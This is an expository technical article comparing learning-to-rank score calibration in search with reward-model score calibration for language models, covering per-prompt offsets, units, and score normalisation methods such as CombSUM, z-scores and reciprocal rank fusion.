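# Search ranking research and the calibration of language model reward scores

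## Ranking scores, reward scores and what their training leaves undetermined

A search engine uses a scoring function that takes a query and a document and returns a number, and it lists documents in order of that number. Work on language models uses the same kind of function, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Both usually learn from comparisons between candidates for a single request. Their scores can therefore order those candidates well but mean different things for different requests, so a score of 2 can mark an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Calibration means giving these scores a fixed meaning. Search ranking researchers have worked on this problem for longer than reward model researchers, largely because the price of an online advertisement depends on the predicted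 probability of a click.

### Scoring and sorting search results

A search engine has too many documents to examine each one closely for every query, so it usually works in two stages, as Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*. A retriever turns the query and each document into vectors separately, and picks the documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's vector. A reranker then reads each of these documents together with the query and gives it a finer score, and the engine sorts the documents by that score.

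Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that fits such scoring functions to examples. Each example consists of a query, a document and a label, which may be a grade from a human assessor or a record of whether a user clicked. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on public datasets including Web30K, which has 31,531 queries and about 119 candidate documents per query, each graded on a five-level scale. Researchers often judge a ranker by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). This measure adds up $(2^{y}-1)/\log_2(k+1)$ over the documents near the top of the list, where $y$ is a document's grade and $k$ its position, and divides the total by the highest value that any ordering could reach. Scores affect NDCG only through the positions, so adding a thousand to every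 score for a query does not change it.

A ranking model is trained by reducing a loss, a number that falls as the model's scores fit the labels better. In a tutorial, Tie-Yan Liu of Microsoft Research Asia divides ranking methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise approaches. A pointwise loss compares each document's score with that document's own label. A pairwise loss takes two documents for the same query and grows when the one with the better label doesn't score clearly higher. RankNet is the standard example. A listwise loss, such as ListNet's, uses the scores and labels of all of a query's documents at once.

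Pairwise and listwise losses usually produce better rankings than pointwise ones, as Bai and colleagues note, but they do not fix the absolute level of the scores. In *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) show that the popular pairwise and listwise losses depend only on score differences between documents for the same query. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores therefore does not change the loss, a property they call translation invariance. In contrast, the usual pointwise loss for clicks is lowest when the logistic function of the score equals the document's click probability, so any shift from that point makes the fit worse.

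### How a reward model learns from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then tune a language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model as a pretrained language model with a small added linear layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

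The link between scores and preferences is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate sports teams from match results. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Developers look for the reward function under which the observed preferences are most probable, which amounts to minimising

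$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A pair with equal scores adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the sum in this average. If the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, the pair adds 0.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the pair adds 2.13. This loss is the same as RankNet's except for the variable names.

The logistic shape follows from an assumption about how annotators choose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes this assumption explicit. Suppose that every response has a true value, that each annotator perceives this value plus a personal error, and that the annotator picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick $y_1$ equals the probability above. If the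 difference is Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's older model, whose curve has nearly the same shape.

Once trained, a reward model can improve a language model's output without further training. In best-of-n, a developer samples $n$ responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used up to 64 samples per prompt for summaries of Reddit posts and up to 32 for dialogue replies.

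Best-of-n looks much like reranking, and Jin and colleagues work out the correspondence. The language model corresponds to the retriever because it proposes candidates, and the reward model corresponds to the reranker because it processes the prompt and response together. The remaining terms correspond as follows.

| Search | Language models |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Retriever | Language model that samples the responses |
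| Reranker | Reward model |
| Keeping the top-ranked document | Best-of-n |
| Click or relevance grade | Rating or preference |
| Query offset: a constant added to all scores for one query | Prompt offset: a constant added to all scores for one prompt |

The row on labels doesn't show that clicks and grades apply to single documents, while preferences apply to pairs of responses. An assessor can give the top grade to ten documents for one query and to none for the next. Clicks and grades therefore carry information about how queries compare, even if a pairwise loss doesn't use it. Preference data records only which response won, so no choice of loss can recover whether both responses were superb or both useless.

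Some reward models learn from labels on single responses. Outcome reward models, for instance, learn from solutions marked right or wrong to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on pointwise labels, such as annotations of toxicity or factual accuracy, do not have the indeterminacy that affects Bradley-Terry reward models.

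### A free constant for every prompt

That indeterminacy takes two lines to prove. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and let $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scores only through such differences. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, depends only on their signs, and so does the ranking of the responses to any one prompt. All three are therefore the same for $r'$ as for $r$. $\blacksquare$

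In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences, which the paper describes as a well-known under-specification.

The constant can differ between prompts, so it can change how responses to different prompts rank against each other. Suppose two responses to a prompt asking for a haiku score 3 and 2, and two responses to a prompt asking for a proof score 1 and 0. Adding 4 to both proof scores makes them 5 and 4, so both proofs now outscore both haikus. With either set of scores, the model predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring haiku 73% of the time, and the higher-scoring proof equally often. Comparing haikus only with haikus and proofs only with proofs therefore can't show which set is right, however many comparisons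 are collected.

Statisticians have long known a milder form of this problem. When analysts fit a Bradley-Terry model to a single set of competitors, one constant is free for the whole set, and they fix it by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, because that choice minimises the total variance of the estimates. Leaderboards that rate chatbots by human votes also have only one free constant. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to connect every model to every other through chains of matches. In preference data for reward models, however, a response is typically compared with only one other response to the same prompt, and no chain of comparisons connects different prompts, so a dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves 100,000 constants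 free.

A convention can also fix the part of a reward score that training leaves undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that normalised rewards to average zero for every prompt. But this only selects one of many equivalent reward functions. It treats the responses to all prompts as equally good on average, even if they aren't.

In practice the constants are far from random, since a single network produces all of them. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged the reward scores for each prompt. They then predicted these averages from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a standard text embedding. On held-out prompts, for one of their three reward models, the prediction explained between 46% and 59% of the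 variance, depending on which language model had written the responses. They suggest that fine-tuning on many prompts with few responses each may push a network towards a single scale, though they call this speculation. The result shows that average scores vary systematically with the prompt, but not that they vary with quality, because a reward model that added five points to every response to a coding prompt would have averages just as easy to predict.

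Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in the conference version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model doesn't need accurate preference probabilities as long as its scores preserve the true order. Their formal condition covers any two prompt-response pairs, including pairs with different prompts, but best-of-n needs only the order among responses to one prompt. A model that ranks the responses to every prompt perfectly can still fail the condition solely because its score offsets differ between prompts.

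### The unit and the zero of the scale

Preferences do settle something beyond order. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores gives

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)},$$

which is the logarithm of the odds that $y_1$ wins. A lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and a lead of two points means 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Doubling all scores would keep every ranking but turn each 73% into 88%, and the loss would register the change. The unit of the scale therefore has a definite size, while its zero can sit anywhere and can sit somewhere else for each prompt. A drawer full of thermometers whose degrees are all the same size, but whose zeros somebody painted on at random, would have the same defect.

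NDCG is invariant to rank-preserving transformations of the scores, but the logistic pairwise loss is invariant to shifts and not to stretching. Writers on ranking sometimes blur this distinction. For example, Bai and colleagues describe the losses of capable rankers as invariant to rank-preserving transformations.

The meaning of one point depends on the annotators. If their errors have a larger spread $b$, the probability that they prefer one response to another becomes $\sigma$ of the difference in true value divided by $b$. Sun and colleagues observe that the fitted scores absorb $b$, so one point measures quality relative to how much people disagree. Their derivation assumes the same spread for every prompt. If people disagree more about some prompts, as they may about poems compared with arithmetic, the same gap in quality would produce a smaller gap in score.

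Data also determine the unit more precisely for close comparisons than for lopsided ones. A small error in a predicted probability $p$ becomes an error in the score difference roughly $1/[p(1-p)]$ times as large. The factor is 4 at $p=0.5$ and about 100 at $p=0.99$, which is why Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. Some changes to the loss also alter what a point means. The loss used to train the reward models for the Llama 2 language model subtracts a margin from the score difference, and the margin is larger when annotators expressed a stronger preference. Prompt offsets still cancel under that loss, but the difference between two scores no longer equals the log-odds of the preference.

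### Three meanings of calibration

Papers on scores use "calibration" to mean at least three different properties, and a reward model can have one without the others.

Yan and colleagues call a scoring function scale calibrated if some monotonic function of the score equals each item's expected label. For example, an advertisement with a predicted click probability of 0.2 should draw a click one time in five, whatever the query. They warn against confusing scale calibration with uncertainty calibration, which aims at confidence intervals. Scale calibration rules out arbitrary offsets for each query, because shifting one query's scores would break their match with the expected labels. It also requires labels for single items, which a reward model trained only on preferences lacks until somebody supplies ratings or similar absolute judgements.

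A reward model is pairwise calibrated if its predicted win probabilities match how often responses actually win. For example, among pairs for which it predicts a 73% chance that the first response wins, the first should win 73% of the time. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss achieves this with enough data and a flexible enough model. Since the predicted probability depends only on the difference between scores within one prompt, both versions of the haiku and proof scores are equally well calibrated pairwise. A developer who finds perfect agreement between a reward model's predicted probabilities and fresh preferences therefore learns nothing about its prompt offsets.

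Calibration can also mean correcting a bias, most often one that favours long responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models and gives a length penalty during training as one remedy. Such a correction changes the score differences between responses to the same prompt, which prompt offsets do not affect. Suppose a response of 600 words scores 2.0 and one of 200 words scores 1.8. A penalty of 0.001 per word lowers the scores to 1.4 and 1.6, so best-of-n now returns the shorter response. If the reward model had also added five points to every response to that prompt, the penalty would not remove them.

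## Which uses need scores that compare across prompts

Developers often use reward scores without comparing them across prompts, and the free constants do no harm in these uses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for such cases. Several reward functions usually fit the training data, however much data there is, and a use tolerates this ambiguity if all of them lead to the same outcome. Preference data leave one constant free for each prompt, so a use of a reward model passes the test if adding an arbitrary constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the outcome unchanged.

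The unit of the scores, meaning the size of one point, can also differ between prompts. A similar test for whether this matters is to multiply all the scores for one prompt by a positive number and see whether the outcome stays the same.

### An example with two prompts

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to each of two prompts, and that the true quality of each response is known.

| Prompt | Response | Score | True quality |
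|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| A | second | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| B | first | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| B | second | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Best-of-2 correctly returns the first response to each prompt. A developer who instead keeps every response that scores above 2.0 keeps both answers to A, with an average quality of 0.4, and discards both answers to B, with an average of 0.75, even though both answers to B are better than either answer to A.

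Adding 4 to both of prompt B's scores would put all four responses in the right order. Preferences provide no evidence that this correction is needed, because it doesn't change the one-point gap on each prompt. One point also represents different amounts of quality on the two prompts, 0.2 on A and 0.3 on B.

### The uses in one table

The table applies both tests to the common uses. KL-regularised policy optimisation is the usual reinforcement learning step, which raises the reward but penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a popular training algorithm that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) has a shorter table of this kind that covers only the offset.

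| Use | Survives a new zero for each prompt? | Survives a new unit for each prompt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with fixed n | Yes | Yes | Only the order within a prompt matters |
| Labelling pairs for preference training | Yes | Yes | Only the sign of a difference matters |
| KL-regularised policy optimisation | Yes | No | The normaliser cancels the offset; the unit alters the strength of the penalty |
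| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | Yes | Yes | The algorithm removes both |
| GRPO without the division | Yes | No | Prompts with a larger unit get larger updates |
| Adding several rewards | Yes | No | Offsets add up to another offset; units act as weights |
| Refusing or deferring below a threshold | No | No | One cut-off applies to all prompts |
| Filtering data from many prompts | No | No | Responses to different prompts compete for places |
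| Routing prompts between models | Yes | Only if costs don't count | All models answer the same prompt |
| Comparing models by mean score on the same prompts | Yes | No | Offsets cancel; prompts with a larger unit count for more |

### Choosing among responses to one prompt

Best-of-n passes both tests as long as $n$ is the same for every prompt. A developer who gives some prompts more samples than others has to compare the expected gains across prompts, and that comparison depends on the unit of the scores.

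Labelling pairs works in much the same way. The developer samples two responses to a prompt, marks the higher-scoring one as preferred and trains a language model on these pairs. Adding a constant to both scores or multiplying both by a positive number doesn't change the label. If the developer also discards pairs with a small gap between scores, or uses the gap as a margin in training, the multiplier matters but the constant still doesn't.

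The counterpart in search is sorting one page of results, where adding the same constant to every score for a query doesn't change the order either. Yan and colleagues say this is why research on learning to rank has paid little attention to the absolute values of scores.

### Policy optimisation with a penalty

In reinforcement learning a language model is called a policy and written $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. For each prompt, KL-regularised optimisation looks for the policy that maximises

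$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before training, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution in closed form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

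The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If $r(x,y)+c(x)$ replaces $r(x,y)$, the numerator gains a factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$. Every term of $Z(x)$ gains the same factor, so it cancels and the optimal policy doesn't change. $\blacksquare$

The unit does not cancel, because multiplying the scores for one prompt by $a$ turns the exponent into $a\,r(x,y)/\beta$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$ for that prompt. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which were equally likely before training and whose scores differ by one point. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gives the better one 88% of the time. Doubling the unit raises this to 98%. The policy can therefore move further on prompts where the reward model has a larger unit.

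In practice, training approaches the optimum through noisy steps. Each sampled response contributes its reward times $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes the response more likely. An offset contributes nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

This is the standard argument for subtracting a baseline from the reward. A large offset can still add noise, because its effect on the training updates cancels only over many samples. Practical algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting an estimate of the prompt's average reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a separate network to make this estimate.

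The unit also affects how quickly a policy improves in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the rewards of a policy's likely responses to the same prompt have low variance. Their lower bound on the time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of that variance, averaged over prompts. Shrinking all scores tenfold divides the variance by 100 and raises the bound about 4.6 times, if the strength of the penalty stays the same. Pair accuracy doesn't reflect this change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Offsets don't affect the bound, because they leave the variance within a prompt unchanged.

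### What GRPO removes

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and replaces each reward with

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Adding the same offset to every score shifts $R_i$ and the mean equally, so it cancels in the numerator. Changing the unit multiplies the numerator and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two, the result is always $+1$ for the better response and $-1$ for the other. Scores of 2.00 and 2.01 therefore produce the same update as scores of 0 and 5.

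That example also shows the drawback of dividing, which removes real differences in how much the responses vary along with arbitrary differences in the unit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where nearly all the responses get the same reward. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide.

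Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, with a weight of $\sigma$ under GRPO and $\sigma^2$ without the division. With eight answers, GRPO gives an even split a weight of 0.5 and a single right answer a weight of 0.33. Without the division, the weights are 0.25 and 0.11, so the prompt with a single right answer counts for less relative to the even split. Subtracting the mean only rescales an unbiased estimate by a constant, so the division is the step that changes the objective.

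Vojnovic and Yun describe the same step in terms of the KL penalty. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ amounts to replacing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$, so the penalty is weakest where the policy's responses get similar scores. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives the same reward term as ordinary KL-regularised training, up to a constant factor.

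Which version is better depends on where the rewards come from. Liu and colleagues had automatic checkers in mind. A checker's 1 means the same thing on every question, so the division has no difference in units to correct. A reward model trained on preferences might well have such differences. Dividing would protect against them, but it would also treat trivial gaps like large ones.

### Combining several rewards

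Developers often want responses that do well on several counts, such as being helpful and following a format, so they add up a weighted reward for each. If each reward has its own prompt offset, the sum's offset is the weighted total of those offsets, which does no harm when comparing responses to the same prompt. Differences in scale still matter, because a reward whose scores spread over ten points will dominate one whose scores spread over a single point, even if the developer gave them equal weights.

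*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in a medical system that adds checklist marks of 0 or 1 to a reward model's unbounded scores. Before reinforcement learning starts, the system samples responses from the language model, then uses fixed statistics from that sample to normalise each reward. This keeps each reward on the same scale throughout training, but it doesn't make the scale the same across prompts.

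*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within each group before adding them. In a tool-calling test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO, which normalises only the sum. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. These results, averaged over five runs, fit the argument about units, but they don't isolate the effect of units, because dropping the division also made training less stable.

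When a response's score is the minimum of several rewards, offsets that differ between rewards can change the ranking even within one prompt. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 for helpfulness and 1 and 2 for safety. The minima are 1 and 2, so the second response wins. Adding 5 to both safety scores changes the minima to 5 and 3, so the first wins. To address this, *MPO* (2025) subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from each reward, using that reward's own normaliser. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses is then 1 for every reward, so no reward can be lower than another on every response and decide the minimum by itself.

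### Thresholds, filters and auctions

A chatbot might refuse, or defer to a person, when its best response scores below some cut-off. If all prompts share one cut-off, an offset changes which prompts pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability, and that safety gating and routing need an extra layer to turn scores into calibrated probabilities. If the offsets are wrong, that layer must take the prompt into account, because any increasing function of the score alone would still place both answers to prompt A above both answers to prompt B.

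Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well a threshold carries over to new prompts, using six open reward models and HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. They set each model's threshold to keep 30% of the responses to half of the prompts. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. Better responses in HelpSteer2 could explain part of that increase. In a separate test, they fitted thresholds to limit the share of kept responses with a low rating, and this share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models.

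Filtering training data has the same requirements, even without an explicit threshold. A developer who keeps the top 30% of a pool ranks responses to different prompts against each other, so both the zero and the unit of the scores affect which responses are kept. In the example, keeping the top half of the four responses selects both answers to prompt A.

Offsets between prompts can distort a comparison of language models by average reward unless all the models answer the same prompts. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts, in twenty arrangements. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in zero to twelve of the arrangements, depending on the reward model.

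Some uses of search also need scores that compare across queries. For example, an alert service that emails new documents to people with stored queries needs a cut-off score. If scores run high for one query and low for another, one subscriber gets too many documents while another gets none.

Advertising auctions go further, because they calculate with the predicted click probability. Yan and colleagues explain that search companies need calibrated click probabilities to compute what an advertiser pays per click. If an advertisement has a 2% chance of a click and the advertiser pays \$2 per click, showing it earns 4 cents on average. Adding 1 to its score, the log-odds of a click, raises the predicted probability to 5.3% and the predicted earnings to 10.5 cents, although the actual chance of a click is still 2%. Most work on search advertising therefore kept to pointwise losses, even though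 other losses could produce better rankings.

### Routing prompts to models

A router decides which language model should answer a prompt before any model has answered it. Hasanaliyev and colleagues built one from the predictions of average reward described earlier. For each of five language models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, they trained a linear predictor of the reward that the model would earn on a given prompt. Their router sends prompt $x$ to the model $i$ with the highest value of

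$$\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x)-\lambda k_i,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x)$ is the predicted reward, $k_i$ is the model's cost, which they took to be proportional to its size, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward the operator would give up to save one unit of cost.

A prompt offset adds the same amount to every model's expected reward, so it doesn't affect which model is chosen. It also doesn't affect a choice based on predicted rewards if all the predictors learn from the same prompts. The predictors were fitted with ridge regression, which is linear in the values it learns to predict, so a shared offset cancels from the difference between two predictions.

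The unit no longer cancels when the decision also depends on cost. Suppose that in the earlier example a large model wrote the first response to each prompt and a small model wrote the second. Suppose also that the large model is worth its cost only if it adds at least 0.25 to quality. The operator should then use the large model for prompt B, where it adds 0.3, but not for prompt A, where it adds 0.2. The score gap is one point on both prompts, so no value of $\lambda$ produces this decision.

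In the study's tests, the router achieved better combinations of reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model or routing at random. For two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that knew each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. It performed about as well as Zooter, an earlier router that learns to predict which model's response will score highest. Zooter trains on a softmax of the models' rewards, which a prompt offset cannot change, so good routing does not show whether the offsets are right.

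Some routers, called cascades, send each prompt to a cheap model first and move on to a more expensive one if the answer scores below a threshold. The threshold requires scores to have a common zero as well as a common unit across prompts.

### How comparable trained scores are in practice

A developer who needs scores that compare across prompts might hope that training has produced them anyway. The main evidence for this is that Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict average rewards from prompts alone. The share of variance explained ($R^2$) given earlier, 0.46 to 0.59, is for OpenAssistant-RM, the most predictable of their reward models. It was 0.29 to 0.45 for GRM-2B-RM and 0.22 to 0.44 for InternLM-RM.

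Part of the predictability comes from broad differences between types of prompt. Within mathematics prompts, the $R^2$ for OpenAssistant-RM fell to between 0.19 and 0.34. For the other two reward models, several values within a category were near zero or negative, so the prediction did no better than guessing the category's average.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tentatively suggest refusals as another possible cause. If refusals get low rewards in the training data whatever the prompt, they could act as a common reference point.

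Checking whether a predictable offset is correct requires judgements from outside the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used human ratings. In HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variance in these ratings (an estimated share of −0.01), but for a share of 0.34 to 0.64 in the scores of the six reward models. A linear model could still use the prompt to predict 7% to 31% of the variance in the average rewards. Reward models can thus have predictable differences between prompts where the human ratings have none. Three of the six were trained on ratings of single responses, and their between-prompt shares were not much lower, at 0.34 to 0.57.

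Prompt length is one source of such differences. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts of HelpSteer2 at the median length, all 17 reward models and judges gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings barely differed between the halves. A filter based on the automated scores would therefore tend to discard more answers to long prompts than the human ratings justify.

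HelpSteer2's human annotators rated the responses to a prompt one after another and may have graded them against each other, which would hide real differences between prompts. In the original HelpSteer, where different people rated the responses independently, 26% of the variance in ratings lay between prompts, compared with 45% to 65% for the reward models and judges. On that dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the average score of half of a prompt's responses with the average human rating of the other half, and found a correlation between 0.22 and 0.31. The correlation between the human ratings of the two halves was not much higher, at 0.38, so the offsets contain real information about quality as well as error. Removing them altogether lowered the quality of filtered data in the same study.

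## Normalising scores separately for each query

The oldest way to make scores comparable is to rescale each result list by its own statistics, such as its mean or highest score. This needs no labels or retraining. Search researchers developed it for metasearch, in which a program sends one query to several search engines and merges their results, and for federated search, in which each engine covers a different collection of documents. In both cases the lists are all for the same query, so nearly all of this research compares scores across engines or collections. A developer who pools responses to many prompts has to compare scores across prompts instead.

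The statistics of a list of scores can reflect the scorer's scale or the quality of the items. If two engines score the same documents for the same query, and one engine's scores average 40 while the other's average 0.3, the documents can't explain the difference, so removing it loses nothing. If a reward model's scores average 3 on one prompt and 1 on another, the responses to the first prompt may be better, and normalising each prompt separately would hide that.

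### Adding up the scores of several engines

In 1994, Fox and Shaw, in *Combination of Multiple Searches*, tested several ways of merging five searches over the same documents. Two of their formulas became standard. Let $s_i(d)$ be the score that search $i$ gives document $d$, and let $m(d)$ be the number of searches that give it a score other than zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CombSUM}(d)=\sum_i s_i(d),\qquad \mathrm{CombMNZ}(d)=m(d)\sum_i s_i(d).$$

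CombMNZ gives extra credit to documents that several searches found. Fox and Shaw measured average precision, which is the share of relevant results down to the position of each relevant document, averaged over those documents. On 50 training queries, CombSUM reached 0.262, against 0.225 for the best single search. In the official evaluation, run by the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), CombSUM beat that search on 46 of 50 queries. Combining only two searches usually gave a worse result than the better of the two.

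Fox and Shaw could add raw scores because they had chosen a way of weighting words that gave all five searches a similar range. Engines from different organisations may not have similar ranges, and even a constant offset in one engine's scores can distort the combined ranking. A search engine returns only its top documents, and a missing score is usually counted as zero, so if one engine adds 10 to all its scores, every document it returned gains 10 over every document it left out. The offset would cancel if every engine scored every document, as it does when a developer adds several rewards for one prompt.

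### Min-max, sum and z-scores

In 2001, Montague and Aslam, in *Relevance Score Normalization for Metasearch*, compared three ways of removing such differences. For a list with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, lowest score $s_{\min}$, highest score $s_{\max}$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they are

$$\text{min-max: }\frac{s_j-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}},\qquad \text{sum: }\frac{s_j-s_{\min}}{\sum_k (s_k-s_{\min})},\qquad \text{z-score: }\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

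The normalised scores from all three methods stay the same if an engine adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by a positive number. The methods differ in how a single extreme score affects them. Min-max turns scores of 10, 9, 8 and 0 into 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. If the engine also returns a document with a score of 50, the first three fall to 0.2, 0.18 and 0.16, and another engine's scores will easily outweigh them.

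Montague and Aslam drew random sets of two to twelve systems from past TREC entries, merged their results and averaged over up to 200 draws. With CombSUM, z-scores almost always did significantly better than min-max, which was then the standard choice. On the TREC 5 queries, CombSUM did worse than the best system in the set when it used min-max scores, but better when it used sum or z-score normalisation. Z-scores performed very poorly with CombMNZ because about half of them are negative. CombMNZ multiplies a document's total score by the number of systems that returned it, so a document with a negative total is penalised more when more systems return it. Shifting the mean from zero to two fixed most of this problem.

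Montague and Aslam describe z-scores as insensitive to outliers, which is fair for TREC lists of up to 1,000 documents but less so for a handful of responses. In a list of $n$ scores, no z-score can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which the top item reaches when all the others tie. This limit is 31.6 for 1,000 documents but only 1.73 for four responses, so an excellent response among three poor ones gets nearly the same z-score as a response slightly better than three tied ones.

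These results apply most directly when a developer combines several reward models on one prompt, although in that case every model scores every response, so there are no missing scores to fill in.

### Merging ranks instead of scores

Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the question of scale by ignoring scores. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give each document

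$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_i \frac{1}{k+r_i(d)},$$

where $r_i(d)$ is its position in ranking $i$ and $k=60$. The constant limits how much one engine can do by putting a document first. With two engines, a document in positions 1 and 5 scores $1/61+1/65=0.0318$ and loses to a document in second place on both lists, which scores 0.0323. With $k=0$ the first document would win by 1.2 to 1. The exact value isn't critical: in a pilot with 30 rankings, mean average precision was 0.207 at $k=0$, 0.2145 at 60 and 0.210 at 500.

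On the TREC 5 entries the method reached 0.339, against 0.324 for CombMNZ and 0.317 for the best single entry. CombMNZ did slightly better on TREC 3, with 0.438 against 0.435. Cormack and colleagues report an average gain of 4% to 5% over each of CombMNZ, the best single system and a voting method called Condorcet fusion. The sizes of the scores are therefore often unnecessary for combining rankings for one query. Ranks provide no information for comparing results across queries, because an engine's first result gets $1/61$ from that engine whatever the query.

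### Estimating relevance from the shape of a list

A more ambitious approach tries to recover the probability that each document is relevant. Manmatha, Rath and Feng (2001), in *Modeling Score Distributions for Combining the Outputs of Search Engines*, found that, for a given query, the scores of relevant documents roughly follow a normal distribution and those of irrelevant documents an exponential one. They fitted a mixture of the two curves to each list without using any relevance labels. If $\lambda$ is the estimated share of relevant documents, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the fitted densities for relevant and irrelevant documents, Bayes' rule gives

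$$P(\text{relevant}\mid s)=\frac{\lambda f_1(s)}{\lambda f_1(s)+(1-\lambda)f_0(s)}.$$

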